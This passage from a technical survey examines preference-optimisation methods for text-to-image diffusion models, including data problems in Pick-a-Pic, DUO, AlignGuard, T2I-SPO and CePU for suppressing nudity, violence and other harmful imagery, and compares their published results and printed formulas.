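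The original paper trained on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The second version has more than a million examples, of which about 12 per cent are ties. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) and *ToPO* follow Wallace and colleagues in dropping the ties, which leaves 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. PickScore learned from ties, with a target of one half for each image, but the Diffusion-DPO loss cannot use them. Training with it therefore leaves out pairs in which a user found both images equally bad.

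### What a losing image represents

The chosen image stayed on the screen and was compared with a new one, so a good image could win several comparisons before losing. The rejected image disappeared, so each image should have lost at most once. When Li and colleagues prepared the data for Diffusion-KTO, they counted 690,538 images that nobody had ever preferred. If they counted the same pairs, at least 160,000 of the 851,293 losses, nearly a fifth, went to images that had won another comparison. Diffusion-DPO trains the model towards such an image in one pair and away from it in another.

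The same counts suggest that the losing images are more varied than the winning ones. The 237,530 images that won at least once won about 3.6 comparisons on average, so the same winners appear repeatedly in training, but most losers appear once.

A picture could also lose because of how the application generated it. The application used Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early versions of SDXL, with various guidance scales. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred Dreamlike to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. A picture of a violinist with perfectly drawn hands might therefore have lost because a low guidance scale made it look dull.

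*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model learns little from a comparison between two good images, and that a comparison between two poor ones gives it no example of what to draw instead.

### Noisy and conflicting labels

Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have chosen carelessly. The experts who matched only 68.0 per cent of users' choices were friends and colleagues of the research team. PickScore matched 70.5 per cent on the same test, also using only the prompt and the images, so some of the choices the experts missed were predictable from other users' tastes. The remaining disagreement comes from carelessness, private intentions and differences in taste, which are hard to tell apart.

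The dataset includes anonymous user identifiers, which can help account for differences in taste. *Personalize at Test Time* uses them to fit separate rewards for only the users with the most comparisons, and sets aside 50 pairs from each for testing. Most methods ignore the identifiers and pool everyone's choices.

Random labelling errors mostly weaken the training signal at first. Diffusion-DPO starts by weighting every pair equally, so if 20 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, they cancel an equal number of correct ones and leave the average signal at 60 per cent of its full strength. Errors can do more damage later in training, because Diffusion-DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label, and mislabelled pairs are likely to be among them.

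### Several criteria in one choice

A user who prefers one image of a violinist to another may be judging the hand, the lighting, the match to the prompt or all of these, but the dataset records only the choice. Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore, a scorer trained on such choices, by generating 100 images for each of 100 prompts and comparing the image it ranked best with those chosen by other scorers. PickScore's choice had a higher aesthetic score than ordinary CLIP's for 68.5 per cent of prompts, and it matched the prompt better than the aesthetic scorer's choice for 90.5 per cent. PickScore had therefore learned both criteria, and it sometimes picked a prettier image that matched the prompt less well.

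An image of a beautifully lit violinist with six fingers on one hand can be preferred to one of a flatly lit violinist with five. The loss then pushes the model away from the correct hand, and only other preference pairs can offset this.

### Images older than the model

Tee and colleagues believe that even the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic look worse than SDXL's own output. Their aesthetic scores for the two base models are consistent with this view, as is the age of the images, which date from 2023 or earlier.

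| Method | SD 1.5, aesthetic score | SDXL, aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.285 | 5.885 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.382 | 5.888 |
| Bounded DPO | 5.446 | 5.804 |
| Diff-SNPO | 5.626 | 5.813 |
| Diffusion-NPO | 5.538 | 5.945 |

All four methods improved the weaker model's score, but Bounded DPO and Diff-SNPO lowered the stronger model's. Tee and colleagues blame the dataset because the same pattern appears with several methods. They also cite CHATS, but its score on SDXL fell by only about 0.006, well within the margin of error. The dataset can't be the whole explanation, because Diffusion-NPO also learns from human choices between images, yet it raised SDXL's score.

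The losing images also become outdated, because they show the typical faults of 2023 models and a newer model gains little from avoiding faults it no longer has. *Linear-DPO* nevertheless uses the same pairs to train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Online training avoids this problem by taking its negatives from the current model, and Self-NPO makes them from the model's own flawed output without human labels.

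### Small collections for one fault

Before large preference datasets became standard, some teams collected labels for a single fault. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced D3PO, which applies the DPO loss to each denoising step of images the model has just generated.

One experiment to improve hands used the prompt "1 hand" and generated images in groups of seven from the same starting noise. A person tagged the deformed hands. The method treats every untagged image as better than every tagged one in its group, and does not rank the tagged or untagged images among themselves. A group with three deformed hands can therefore supply 12 pairs, while a group in which all seven are deformed supplies none.

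Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 images in each of five rounds and used the model from each round as the reference model for the next. The share of normal hands rose markedly, though the paper shows this only as a curve. After training, some hands were still deformed, and most hands were open with the fingers spread. That may be the easiest pose for drawing five fingers, and the experiment did not test whether the model could draw a hand holding a bow. In a similar test with an anime model, the share of deformed characters fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

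For safety, they used 14 suggestive phrases, such as "provocative art", and labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds. One person judged the images and another checked the labels. All the sample images they show from the final model are safe, but the prompts were suggestive phrases like those used in training, so the samples don't show how the model responds to explicit requests.

A third experiment, on how well images match their prompts, gives some evidence that the rejected images help. In each of ten rounds, 16 people compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts. D3PO raised ImageReward from 0.04 to 0.27, while training on only the preferred images raised it to 0.08. When human raters chose between four models, D3PO received 55.7 per cent of the votes and the preferred-only model received 11 per cent. The two methods also update the model differently, so the rejected images may not account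 for the whole gap.

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, needed far fewer labels because they did not fine-tune the image model. They trained a small reward model to estimate the probability $r$ that an image is acceptable, and used it to guide sampling. In their experiment with Stable Diffusion, the sampler estimates the finished picture $\hat x_0$ at each step and adjusts the noise prediction:

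$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \omega\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log r(\hat x_0)$$

The gradient points towards a more acceptable image, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the sampler follows it. The table shows the share of bad images before and after adding this guidance.

| Unwanted feature | Bad examples used | Labelling time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
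| Watermarks on churches | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of fish | 30 | Up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stray text in portraits (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 100 | Up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The bedrooms are the closest match to malformed hands, because the fault is easy to see but hard to define. They also required the most labels, about 900. Yoon and colleagues labelled the images themselves and needed thousands more labels to measure the results. They judged by eye whether the remaining images were still varied.

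The fish experiment also compared labelling in rounds with labelling all at once. After each round, the researchers retrained the reward model and used it to guide the next round's images, so people labelled the mistakes that the previous reward model had missed. Two rounds, with 20 bad and 20 good examples in total, reduced the share of faces to 7.5 per cent, while the same number of examples in one batch reduced it to 10.7 per cent. With 30 of each, three rounds reduced it to 2.2 per cent and a single batch reduced it to 6.8 per cent. Extra refinement during sampling brought the three-round result to the 1.0 per cent in the table.

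These results are evidence for collecting fresh negatives, but they don't show that 30 examples would be enough for fine-tuning. As with a negative branch, anyone who controls the sampler can switch the guidance off.

### Labels from automatic scorers

An automatic scorer can label far more images than people can. Yang and colleagues also trained D3PO on comparisons made by such scorers, with 80 images in each of 400 rounds. The training used only which image scored higher, yet D3PO performed nearly as well as methods that used the scores themselves.

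The same experiments show how closely a model's images follow the scorer's criterion. Training with smaller image files ranked as better produced pictures with less detail and simpler backgrounds, while ranking larger files as better produced richer textures. A reward model trained on human choices has subtler biases, but training can exaggerate them in the same way. Careless human errors partly cancel over many pairs, but if a scorer doesn't penalize extra fingers, that error recurs throughout the data.

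Labelling new images with PickScore also carries over the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users. Vision-language models can instead answer specific questions about an image, but they miss faults that nobody asks about and faults they can't recognize. Safety researchers can avoid some labelling by generating paired safe and unsafe versions of a scene, although the labels are only as reliable as the generator.

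### Learning from "implicit" feedback

Implicit feedback usually means behaviour, such as downloading one image and abandoning another. Wu and colleagues did not use such records, despite their paper's title. They ranked the Pick-a-Pic training images by HPSv2 and kept the top 500 as good examples. As negatives, they used half-finished images from an older copy of the model being trained, which did not require people to reject any images.

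Leaving out terms that do not affect the gradient, their loss is

$$L = \lVert\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is a good example with noise $\bar\epsilon$ added, and $x_t$ is a partly denoised image from the older copy. The first term is ordinary training on good examples. The second term pushes the new model's predictions away from the older copy's. This second term can decrease without limit, so training skips an example once the loss falls below a threshold, and periodically updates the older copy to match the new model.

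When the two copies are identical, the second term has no gradient. Once the good examples have moved the model, the second term pushes it further in the same direction. These negatives therefore carry no information about what is wrong with a particular image. Even a correctly drawn violinist counts as a negative if it came from the older copy.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method's images scored higher than those from ordinary training on the same 500 images for 71.2 per cent of Pick-a-Pic prompts on PickScore, 58.0 per cent on aesthetic score and 57.8 per cent on ImageReward. This is evidence that the negative term helps. The choice of good examples still reflects HPSv2's biases, so Wu and colleagues did not use HPSv2 to measure these results.

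### Cleaner pairs or more pairs

Some recent work filters the pairs instead of collecting more. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) favours pairs whose reward scores differ widely. For a prompt about a cat knight, such a pair might contain one image with a cat and one without. The paper argues that pairs with similar scores are noisier and slow training. However, if the scorer doesn't detect errors in hands, this filter could discard a pair of violinist images that differ only in the number of fingers.

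*OSPO* (2025) checks both images in a pair against a list of questions. It keeps the pair only if the preferred image's overall match to the prompt is at least 0.6 and the dispreferred image fails at least one question. This addresses the pairs that Wu and colleagues criticize, in which both images are good or both are bad, but a sixth finger would count as a fault only if one of the questions covered hands.

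*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) relabels the Pick-a-Pic data by gathering all the images for a prompt and scoring them with a reward model, then trains on the resulting list. An image that won one comparison and lost another then has a single score instead of two conflicting labels, but any bias in the reward model affects the whole list.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) makes negatives by damaging real images. It starts with 25,096 images, keeps the 10,475 most colourful, and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to redraw the most prominent part of each. It then drops pairs in which the damage barely changes PickScore and keeps the 512 whose real images score highest. The process takes about 52 hours on one graphics processor and needs no human labels. Because most of the picture stays the same, the difference between the two images indicates to the model where the fault is. But every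 negative contains traces of the same redrawing tool, so the model may learn to avoid those traces instead of faults that people care about.

Few experiments separate the effect of the negatives' quality from the effect of their number. Wu and colleagues' model got a higher PickScore than the released Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on the full dataset, for 78.4 per cent of prompts. When they first trained the Diffusion-DPO baseline on the same 500 good examples as their own model, that figure fell to 64.0 per cent, so much of the advantage came from choosing better positives. People preferred their method to this stronger baseline 56.67 per cent of the time.

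Training on better-looking pairs can also make Diffusion-DPO slightly worse, as it did in the CHATS experiments. A filter that improves both images in a pair can remove the contrast that a pairwise loss learns from.

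## Preference training against sexual, violent and hateful images

The tests of Diffusion-KTO showed that general preference data does not teach a model to avoid nudity. A developer who wants to suppress nudity, gore or hateful imagery can keep the pairwise loss but has to use pairs in which the dispreferred image contains the forbidden content and the preferred image does not, regardless of which looks better.

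### Matched pairs

Park and colleagues' method, direct unlearning optimization (DUO), trains the model on images. Most earlier unlearning methods worked on prompts, training the model to treat a forbidden prompt as if it were harmless. But people can describe the same picture in many ways, and a model that no longer responds to one wording may still respond to another. DUO aims to remove the visual content whatever the prompt, so it leaves the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, unchanged.

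An unsafe image alone doesn't specify which of its contents the model should forget. Park and colleagues give the example of a nude woman in a forest. As a simplification, suppose the gradient for this image has three equal parts, for the forest, the woman and the nudity, written (1, 1, 1). Gradient ascent on the image weakens all three. If the preferred image shows the same woman in the same forest with clothes on, its gradient is (1, 1, 0), ignoring the clothes. The pairwise update then moves along (1, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (0, 0, −1), which weakens only the nudity.

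The cancellation depends on how closely the pictures match. The obvious way to make the safe picture is to change the unsafe word in the prompt and generate again, but Park and colleagues found that this often changed other things too. If the forest becomes a street, the update also pushes the model away from forests. They instead edit the unsafe picture with SDEdit, an existing image-editing technique:

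1. They generate a picture that contains the unwanted concept.
2. They add noise to it, up to 75 per cent of the way through the noise schedule. With Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, this leaves the original picture at about a quarter of its strength.
3. They denoise the result with classifier-free guidance, using "dressed" as the prompt and the unwanted concept as the negative prompt.

Enough of the original image remains to preserve the layout and pose, while the sampler redraws the detail. The NudeNet detector checks both images, and the program repeats the process if the unsafe one contains no nudity or the safe one still does. Park and colleagues made 256 pairs for nudity, but results improved little beyond 64 pairs.

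Violence was harder because it covers many different things. Training one LoRA on all of it was unstable, so the researchers trained separate LoRAs for blood, suffering, guns and horror, with 64 pairs each, and merged them. A gun occupies one part of a picture, but horror may involve the whole scene, so a safe version of a horror picture probably shares less with the original.

### The DUO loss and its misprints

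The loss is Diffusion-DPO on these pairs plus a term that preserves the model's other abilities. In the notation used for Diffusion-DPO, with the safe image as $w$ and the unsafe image as $l$, it should read

$$L_{\text{DUO}} = -\log\sigma\big(-B\,[\Delta_w - \Delta_l]\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Park and colleagues apply this term only at full noise, where none of the unsafe image is visible, so it doesn't interfere with forgetting. Sampling also starts from pure noise, so the term keeps the first step close to the original model's and leaves the later steps free to change.

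The printed loss differs from this in two signs. One mistake is in $\Delta_l$, the change in the denoising error on the unsafe image since training began. It should be the current error minus the reference model's error, but the paper prints a plus. Both the appendix derivation, which starts from a difference of log-ratios, and the sentence explaining the formula give a minus.

The reference model's error would affect training even though the model is frozen, because the plus sign would add $2B$ times that error to the sigmoid's input. With $B = 500$ and a reference error of 0.1, the input would start at 100 instead of 0. The weight on the pair would then be about $10^{-43}$, too small for the model to learn anything from it.

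The other error puts the preservation term inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, which would reward the model for drifting away from the original. Since the experiments removed nudity and preserved other content, both errors are almost certainly in the typesetting, not the code.

### What DUO achieved

Park and colleagues tested DUO mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. For nudity, DUO's defence success rate was close to 90 per cent against every attack in their main comparison, including one that requires access to the model's weights. At that rate, DUO preserved ordinary pictures about as well as SPM, the best of the prompt-based methods they tested.

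Lower values of the constant $B$ allow more forgetting but also more drift. The paper recommends 500 against attackers who can only type prompts and 250 against those who have the model's weights. The table shows FID on 30,000 ordinary captions, where lower is better.

| Model | After removing nudity | After removing violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 13.52 | 13.52 |
| ESD, a prompt-based method | 14.07 | 16.87 |
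| SPM | 14.05 | 13.53 |
| DUO, $B = 1000$ | | 13.37 |
| DUO, $B = 500$ | 13.65 | 18.28 |
| DUO, $B = 250$ | 13.59 | |

Removing nudity hardly affected ordinary pictures. Removing violence had little effect at $B = 1000$ but did clear damage at 500, and the defence was less complete than for nudity. (The paper also gives a CLIP score of 19.88 for nudity at $B = 500$, against 30.95 for the original model. This is probably another misprint, because the stronger setting scored 30.84.)

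The preservation term matters most at low values of $B$. Pictures for ordinary captions became unrecognisable without it but stayed plausible with it at the same setting. Park and colleagues also found that the trained model could still draw ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, which training against blood might also have removed. They concede that content too similar in appearance to the target may still be degraded, and suggest adding pairs that cover it.

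Two features of the evaluation inflate the defence rate. NudeNet both checked the training pairs and scored the results, so nudity it can't recognise could go undetected at both stages. The defence rate also counts any picture without detected nudity as a success, even if the picture is useless. Under the attack that uses the weights, DUO's outputs were completely corrupted. That is enough to block an attacker, but the model did not draw a safe picture instead.

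Later evidence supports the main result. When Patel and colleagues applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran a standard set of risky prompts, NudeNet detected 21 exposed body parts, down from 291, and the CLIP score fell only from 0.317 to 0.313. Park and colleagues themselves applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, without worsening FID.

### AlignGuard: seven categories at once

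DUO needs a new set of pairs for each concept, and someone has to choose the concepts. In 2025 Runtao Liu and colleagues presented AlignGuard, first called SafetyDPO, which applies the same kind of loss on a much larger scale. Its dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs of images covering 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate, sexual content and violence.

AlignGuard trains a separate LoRA, called an expert, for each category, so that learning to avoid gore doesn't disturb what the model has learned about nudity. It then merges the seven experts into one by running prompts through all of them, finding which expert is most active at each weight, and keeping that expert's value there. Each expert therefore keeps its full strength where it is most active. Averaging the experts would leave each with a seventh of its strength, and adding them up could make their changes conflict.

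CoProV2's pairs are less closely matched than DUO's. In *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise CoProV2 for producing its safe images mainly by editing the prompt, the approach Park and colleagues rejected. Accidental differences between the paired images should partly average out over hundreds of concepts and thousands of scenes, but a consistent difference would not. For example, if the edited prompts tend to give plainer images, the model learns that plain images are safer.

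Ruan and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison with concept-removal methods, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 throughout. ESD fine-tunes the model to predict the same noise whether or not the forbidden prompt is present, while UCE and RECE use a formula to edit the weights directly. The table shows the share of images judged inappropriate on I2P, a set of prompts that often lead to such images.

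| Method | Sexual prompts | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 31.90% | 35.49% |
| ESD | 5.05% | 21.31% |
| UCE | 5.80% | 24.15% |
| RECE | 4.70% | 23.52% |
| AlignGuard | 10.53% | 13.18% |

AlignGuard was the weakest of the four on sexual content but by far the best across all categories combined. Nudity looks similar from image to image and a few words describe it well, so editing the model's response to those words works well. Hate and harassment take many visual forms, and training on a broad collection of examples seems to help more with them. The result is more credible because it comes from a team with a competing method, which had no reason to favour AlignGuard.

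### Putting a price on harm

AlignGuard also made ordinary pictures worse. On safe prompts from Pick-a-Pic, Ruan and colleagues found that it lowered ImageReward from 0.161 to −0.106 and the CLIP score from 27.5 to 25.9. They attribute this to an objective based only on safety. If the safe image in a pair is dull or doesn't match part of the prompt, the loss still trains the model to favour it.

They call this the Sleeping Venus dilemma, after Giorgione's Renaissance painting of a reclining nude goddess. When a user asks for that painting, a model trained only for safety may produce a censored, poor-quality picture that doesn't match the request, because its training didn't reward artistic value.

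Synergistic preference optimization (T2I-SPO) revises an earlier method called SC-DPO. It scores every image for quality and for harm, then uses the combined score to decide which image in a pair is preferred.

The harm score comes from a safety cost model, a CLIP image encoder with a small extra layer. To train it, Ruan and colleagues gathered pairs that combine a harmful image with either another harmful image or a safe one, and asked GPT-4o which was more harmful. If both fell on the same level of a four-level scale, GPT-4o still had to choose. For a pair in which image $a$ is more harmful than image $b$, the main loss should be

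$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(a) - C(b)\big) - \eta\,\big[\log\sigma(S_a C(a)) + \log\sigma(S_b C(b))\big]$$

where $C$ is the cost, $\eta$ is a weight, and $S$ is $+1$ for a harmful image and $-1$ for a safe one. The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss with harm in place of preference. The second gives the scale a fixed zero, with harmful images above it and safe ones below. (The paper prints a plus before $\eta$, which would reverse this.)

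With that loss alone, the costs of safe images varied too much, so the model would have rated one harmless landscape riskier than another. A further term pulls the costs of all safe images towards a common average.

The combined score is

$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda\,C$$

where $R$ is PickScore and $\lambda = 0.15$. The costs in Ruan and colleagues' tests suggest a realistic range. On one set of sexual prompts, images from the untrained model had an average cost of 0.50, compared with about −7.5 after T2I-SPO training. A gap of 8 is worth 1.2 points of PickScore, as in these invented examples.

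| Image | PickScore | Safety cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
| Safe and well drawn | 20.0 | −8 | 21.2 |
| Safe but badly drawn | 19.0 | −8 | 20.2 |

The well-drawn safe image scores higher than the unsafe one, but the badly drawn safe image scores lower. In the second case, the label flips and training moves the model towards the unsafe image. This happens because the penalty for harm is finite, so a large enough difference in quality can outweigh it. A developer who regards some content as unacceptable at any quality would not want this. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 would prevent the flip in this example. But a very high $\lambda$ turns the method back into ordinary safety-only training, and Ruan and colleagues found that images then matched the prompt less well.

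Once the labels are set, the loss is standard Diffusion-DPO, so the size of the difference between the two combined scores doesn't affect it. The printed formula is missing the minus sign before its scaling constant and, if used as written, would train the model towards the dispreferred image.

### LibraAlign-100K

The data for T2I-SPO, which Ruan and colleagues call LibraAlign-100K, has two parts. They report about 90,000 pairs in the first part, used to train the cost model, and 10,760 in the second, used to train the image model. But their comparison of datasets lists only 90,760 pairs in total, so the first part may be nearer 80,000.

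For 8,265 of the pairs in the second part, they generated a harmful image with SDXL, had GPT-4 write a safe version of the prompt, and used SDXL to redraw the image to match the new prompt. The redrawn image keeps the background, composition and style. This essentially extends DUO's idea of matched pairs to 634 concepts.

The other 2,495 pairs, nearly a quarter of the training set, are ordinary preference data from Pick-a-Pic, with two safe images of different quality in each pair.

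If the loss on a pair falls much more slowly than the batch average, the training program also adds altered copies of the pair's images to the batch, for example with sharpening or shifted colours. This lowered the final training loss. But in the experiments on likelihood displacement, a lower preference loss sometimes came with worse pictures, so the lower loss alone is weak evidence that the copies help.

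### T2I-SPO compared with AlignGuard

On I2P's sexual prompts, T2I-SPO reduced the share of inappropriate images to 4.40 per cent, compared with 10.53 per cent for AlignGuard. Across all seven categories, AlignGuard had the lower share, at 13.18 per cent against 17.07. Ruan and colleagues report that T2I-SPO had the lower average safety cost across those categories, so its remaining failures may be milder. However, they measured safety cost with their own cost model, which they also used to label T2I-SPO's training data, giving the method an advantage on that measure. It also has an advantage on the UAScore, the combined measure they propose, because the score is built from PickScore and safety cost, the two quantities that T2I-SPO's labels reward.

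NudeNet is a more independent check. The next table separates its more explicit detections from the rest, on I2P and on a second set of sexual prompts, NSFW-56K.

| Detections | No safety training | AlignGuard | T2I-SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts, genitalia, buttocks (I2P) | 210 | 30 | 4 |
| Feet, bellies, armpits (I2P) | 275 | 107 | 39 |
| Breasts, genitalia, buttocks (NSFW-56K) | 992 | 37 | 68 |
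| Feet, bellies, armpits (NSFW-56K) | 1,001 | 433 | 235 |

Ruan and colleagues report only the total number of detections and the number for each body part. T2I-SPO has a lower total than AlignGuard on both sets, but on NSFW-56K the difference comes entirely from feet, bellies and armpits. On that set, AlignGuard left about half as many explicit detections as T2I-SPO.

T2I-SPO's advantage in quality is clearer. Its ImageReward was higher than both AlignGuard's and the original model's on three sets of prompts, reaching 0.282 on the safe Pick-a-Pic prompts. Its PickScore and CLIP score were slightly below the original model's but above AlignGuard's. The 2,495 pairs from Pick-a-Pic may account for some of this advantage, since AlignGuard had no such data. The comparison changes the pairs, the labelling rule and the training schedule together, so it doesn't isolate the combined score's effect.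 If the redrawn safe images are nearly as good as the unsafe ones, few labels would flip, and most of the benefit would have to come from better pairs.

On two collections of adversarial prompts, T2I-SPO produced inappropriate images 5.5 and 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 and 33.8 per cent for ESD and 12.0 and 36.8 per cent for UCE.

### A different boundary for each user

T2I-SPO penalizes harm with the same weight $\lambda$ for every user. An art historian who asks for the Sleeping Venus and a primary school that wants no nudity would choose different weights, so a single value cannot suit both.

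*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives the model a description of the user as an additional input. The profile covers things that shape what a person finds harmful, such as age, mental health and beliefs, and enters the network through cross-attention, as the prompt does. With the profile written as $u$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(-B\,[\Delta_w(u) - \Delta_l(u)]\big)$$

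The same image can now be preferred for one profile and dispreferred for another. Those two labels would contradict each other and partly cancel in a pooled dataset, but here the model uses them to learn how the limits of acceptable content differ between profiles. The paper introduces Sage, a dataset of these user-specific preferences, and reports that the method suppressed harmful content better than existing approaches and matched users' limits more closely.

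The case for personal boundaries is strongest where people have good reasons to want different limits. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want to avoid pictures that most people find harmless. A uniform filter would either block a great deal for everyone else or fail to protect that person. Personal boundaries could also reduce the pressure to turn safety features off altogether.

A drawback of adjusting the safety boundary to a user's profile is that the model must keep the ability to draw images that the strictest profile forbids. Whoever supplies the profile controls that ability. A company can verify ages and store profiles on its own servers, but anyone who runs the model at home can enter the most permissive profile. Steering with a negative branch has the same weakness, which makes this method a poor substitute for unlearning when the concern is deliberate misuse.

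Profiles also contain information about health and religion that many users would rather not give to an image generator, and a model may rely on stereotypes when it infers what a person of a certain age or faith finds offensive. Some images also harm people other than the user. A hateful caricature, for example, can harm the people it depicts even if the user who requested it isn't offended. A developer could address this last problem by removing such content for everyone and letting profiles only add restrictions. But if the shared restrictions already excluded nudity, a profile could not make it available to the art historian.

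### Why few-step models need a different loss

Many services now use distilled models instead of running the 50 or so denoising steps for which these losses were designed. Losses based on noise error work less well on distilled models. One reason Patel and colleagues give is that the noise error no longer tracks the error in the clean image.

In an ordinary diffusion model, the two errors are proportional:

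$$\lVert x_0 - f_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x_t)$ is the clean image that the model predicts from the noisy one. Latent consistency models, a common kind of distilled model, instead output

$$f_\theta(x_t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x_t)$$

where $F_\theta$ is the clean image implied by the predicted noise and the two coefficients depend on the step. The errors stay proportional only if $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 0 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 1.

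Forgetting was still poor when Patel and colleagues measured the error in the clean image directly on SD-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion, so that first reason isn't the whole problem. Their second reason seems more important. A consistency model learns to give the same clean image from every noise level along a path, which lets it skip most of the steps, and neither kind of error measures that agreement between levels.

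### Preference training on consistency

Their method, consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning or CePU, keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but replaces the denoising error with a consistency error. For two neighbouring noise levels $t_j$ and $t_{j-1}$, the change relative to the reference model is

$$\Delta^{C} = \lVert f_\theta(x_{t_j}) - f_\theta(x_{t_{j-1}})\rVert^2 - \lVert f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_j}) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_{j-1}})\rVert^2$$

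Both noisy images come from the same picture and the same noise, and differ only in noise level. Training makes the two predictions agree more for the safe picture and less for the unsafe one. It treats the prediction at the lower noise level as a fixed target, so that it doesn't adjust both predictions in response to each other.

The link to likelihood is looser than in Diffusion-DPO. The differences between neighbouring predictions add up to the total error in the clean image, but squaring that sum produces cross terms between different steps, which the method drops because it uses only one pair of neighbours at a time. Patel and colleagues give an example in which dropping these terms makes an improved model score worse. Suppose the differences are 1 and −1 for the trained model, and 0 and 1 for the reference model. The trained model's errors cancel, so it produces exactly the right picture,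 while the reference model misses by 1. But the squared differences add up to 2 for the trained model and 1 for the reference, so the trained model does worse on the consistency measure.

For an unsafe picture, this would count as successful forgetting even though the model had become better at drawing it. They present the measure as a heuristic whose value has to be shown by experiments, and add a second term that keeps predictions on safe pictures and prompts close to the reference model's.

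### Results on few-step models

Patel and colleagues made the training pairs with SDEdit, as DUO does, and used the same pairs for every preference method. Changing the strength of the edit made little difference. They counted NudeNet's detections in images generated from six sets of prompts that were not used in training. The table gives the reduction in detections and the LPIPS between harmless images generated before and after training, for DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a latent consistency model, and SD-Turbo. PSO is a preference method that other researchers designed to improve distilled models.

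| Method | DreamShaper, reduction | DreamShaper, LPIPS | SD-Turbo, reduction | SD-Turbo, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 91.7% | 0.077 | 93.2% | 0.157 |
| DUO | 90.4% | 0.054 | 88.8% | 0.084 |
| PSO | 94.9% | 0.107 | 83.7% | 0.090 |
| AlignGuard | 93.0% | 0.101 | 98.2% | 0.137 |
| CePU | 95.8% | 0.083 | 99.3% | 0.079 |

CePU removed the most nudity on both models, but only about one percentage point more than the next best method. The older losses already removed between 84 and 98 per cent, so Patel and colleagues' description of them as "ineffective" is too strong for nudity. CePU's more useful advantage on SD-Turbo is that it changed harmless pictures less than AlignGuard did. DUO and Diffusion-DPO preserved harmless pictures better than CePU on DreamShaper but left about twice as many detections. Most of the 130 detections left after CePU on DreamShaper came from two of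 the six sets, both adversarial.

The gap was wider when the target was a person's identity. Before training, a face detector recognised Angelina Jolie in 61 per cent of DreamShaper-V8-LCM's pictures. After training with any of the preference methods, it no longer recognised her. But recognition of other celebrities also fell, from 68 per cent to 9 with Diffusion-DPO, 26 with DUO, 33 with AlignGuard and 55 with CePU, so the three older methods made this model forget too much. They made an earlier version of DreamShaper forget too little, and the detector still recognised Jolie in 25 to 34 per cent of its pictures, compared with 19 per cent after training with CePU.

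CePU differs from Diffusion-DPO in both its error measure and its added term for preserving safe content, and these comparisons don't separate their effects. The added term could explain much of the difference for other celebrities.

For ordinary objects, such as a church or a golf ball, there is no obvious image to prefer instead. Patel and colleagues therefore dropped the safe image from the pairwise term and kept the term that preserves other objects. Without the safe image, the pairwise term becomes the forget-only loss, with consistency error in place of noise error. Averaged over ten targets, a classifier's recognition rate fell from 64 per cent to zero for the forgotten object and from 62.2 to 60.9 per cent for the other objects. This is good evidence that a forget-only loss can work on images when the target is narrow and the developer also trains on content to keep.

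A company could avoid the special loss by unlearning first and distilling afterwards. Patel and colleagues tried both orders with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Applying DUO and then distilling left 20 detections on I2P, while distilling and then applying CePU left 19, with almost identical CLIP scores. Unlearning took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and distillation took about 24 hours on four. Training the distilled model directly would therefore save a day of computing if a company already has one, and again each time it revises its list of forbidden content.

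## Measuring what was suppressed and what was lost

A model that can't draw people at all would get a perfect score from a nudity detector. A company that has trained its model against nudity therefore needs to check whether nudity appears less often, whether harmless prompts still work, whether related but permitted subjects can still be drawn, and whether the pictures are still varied. Many papers report only one or two scores, which cover some of these or mix several together.

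### A test for each question

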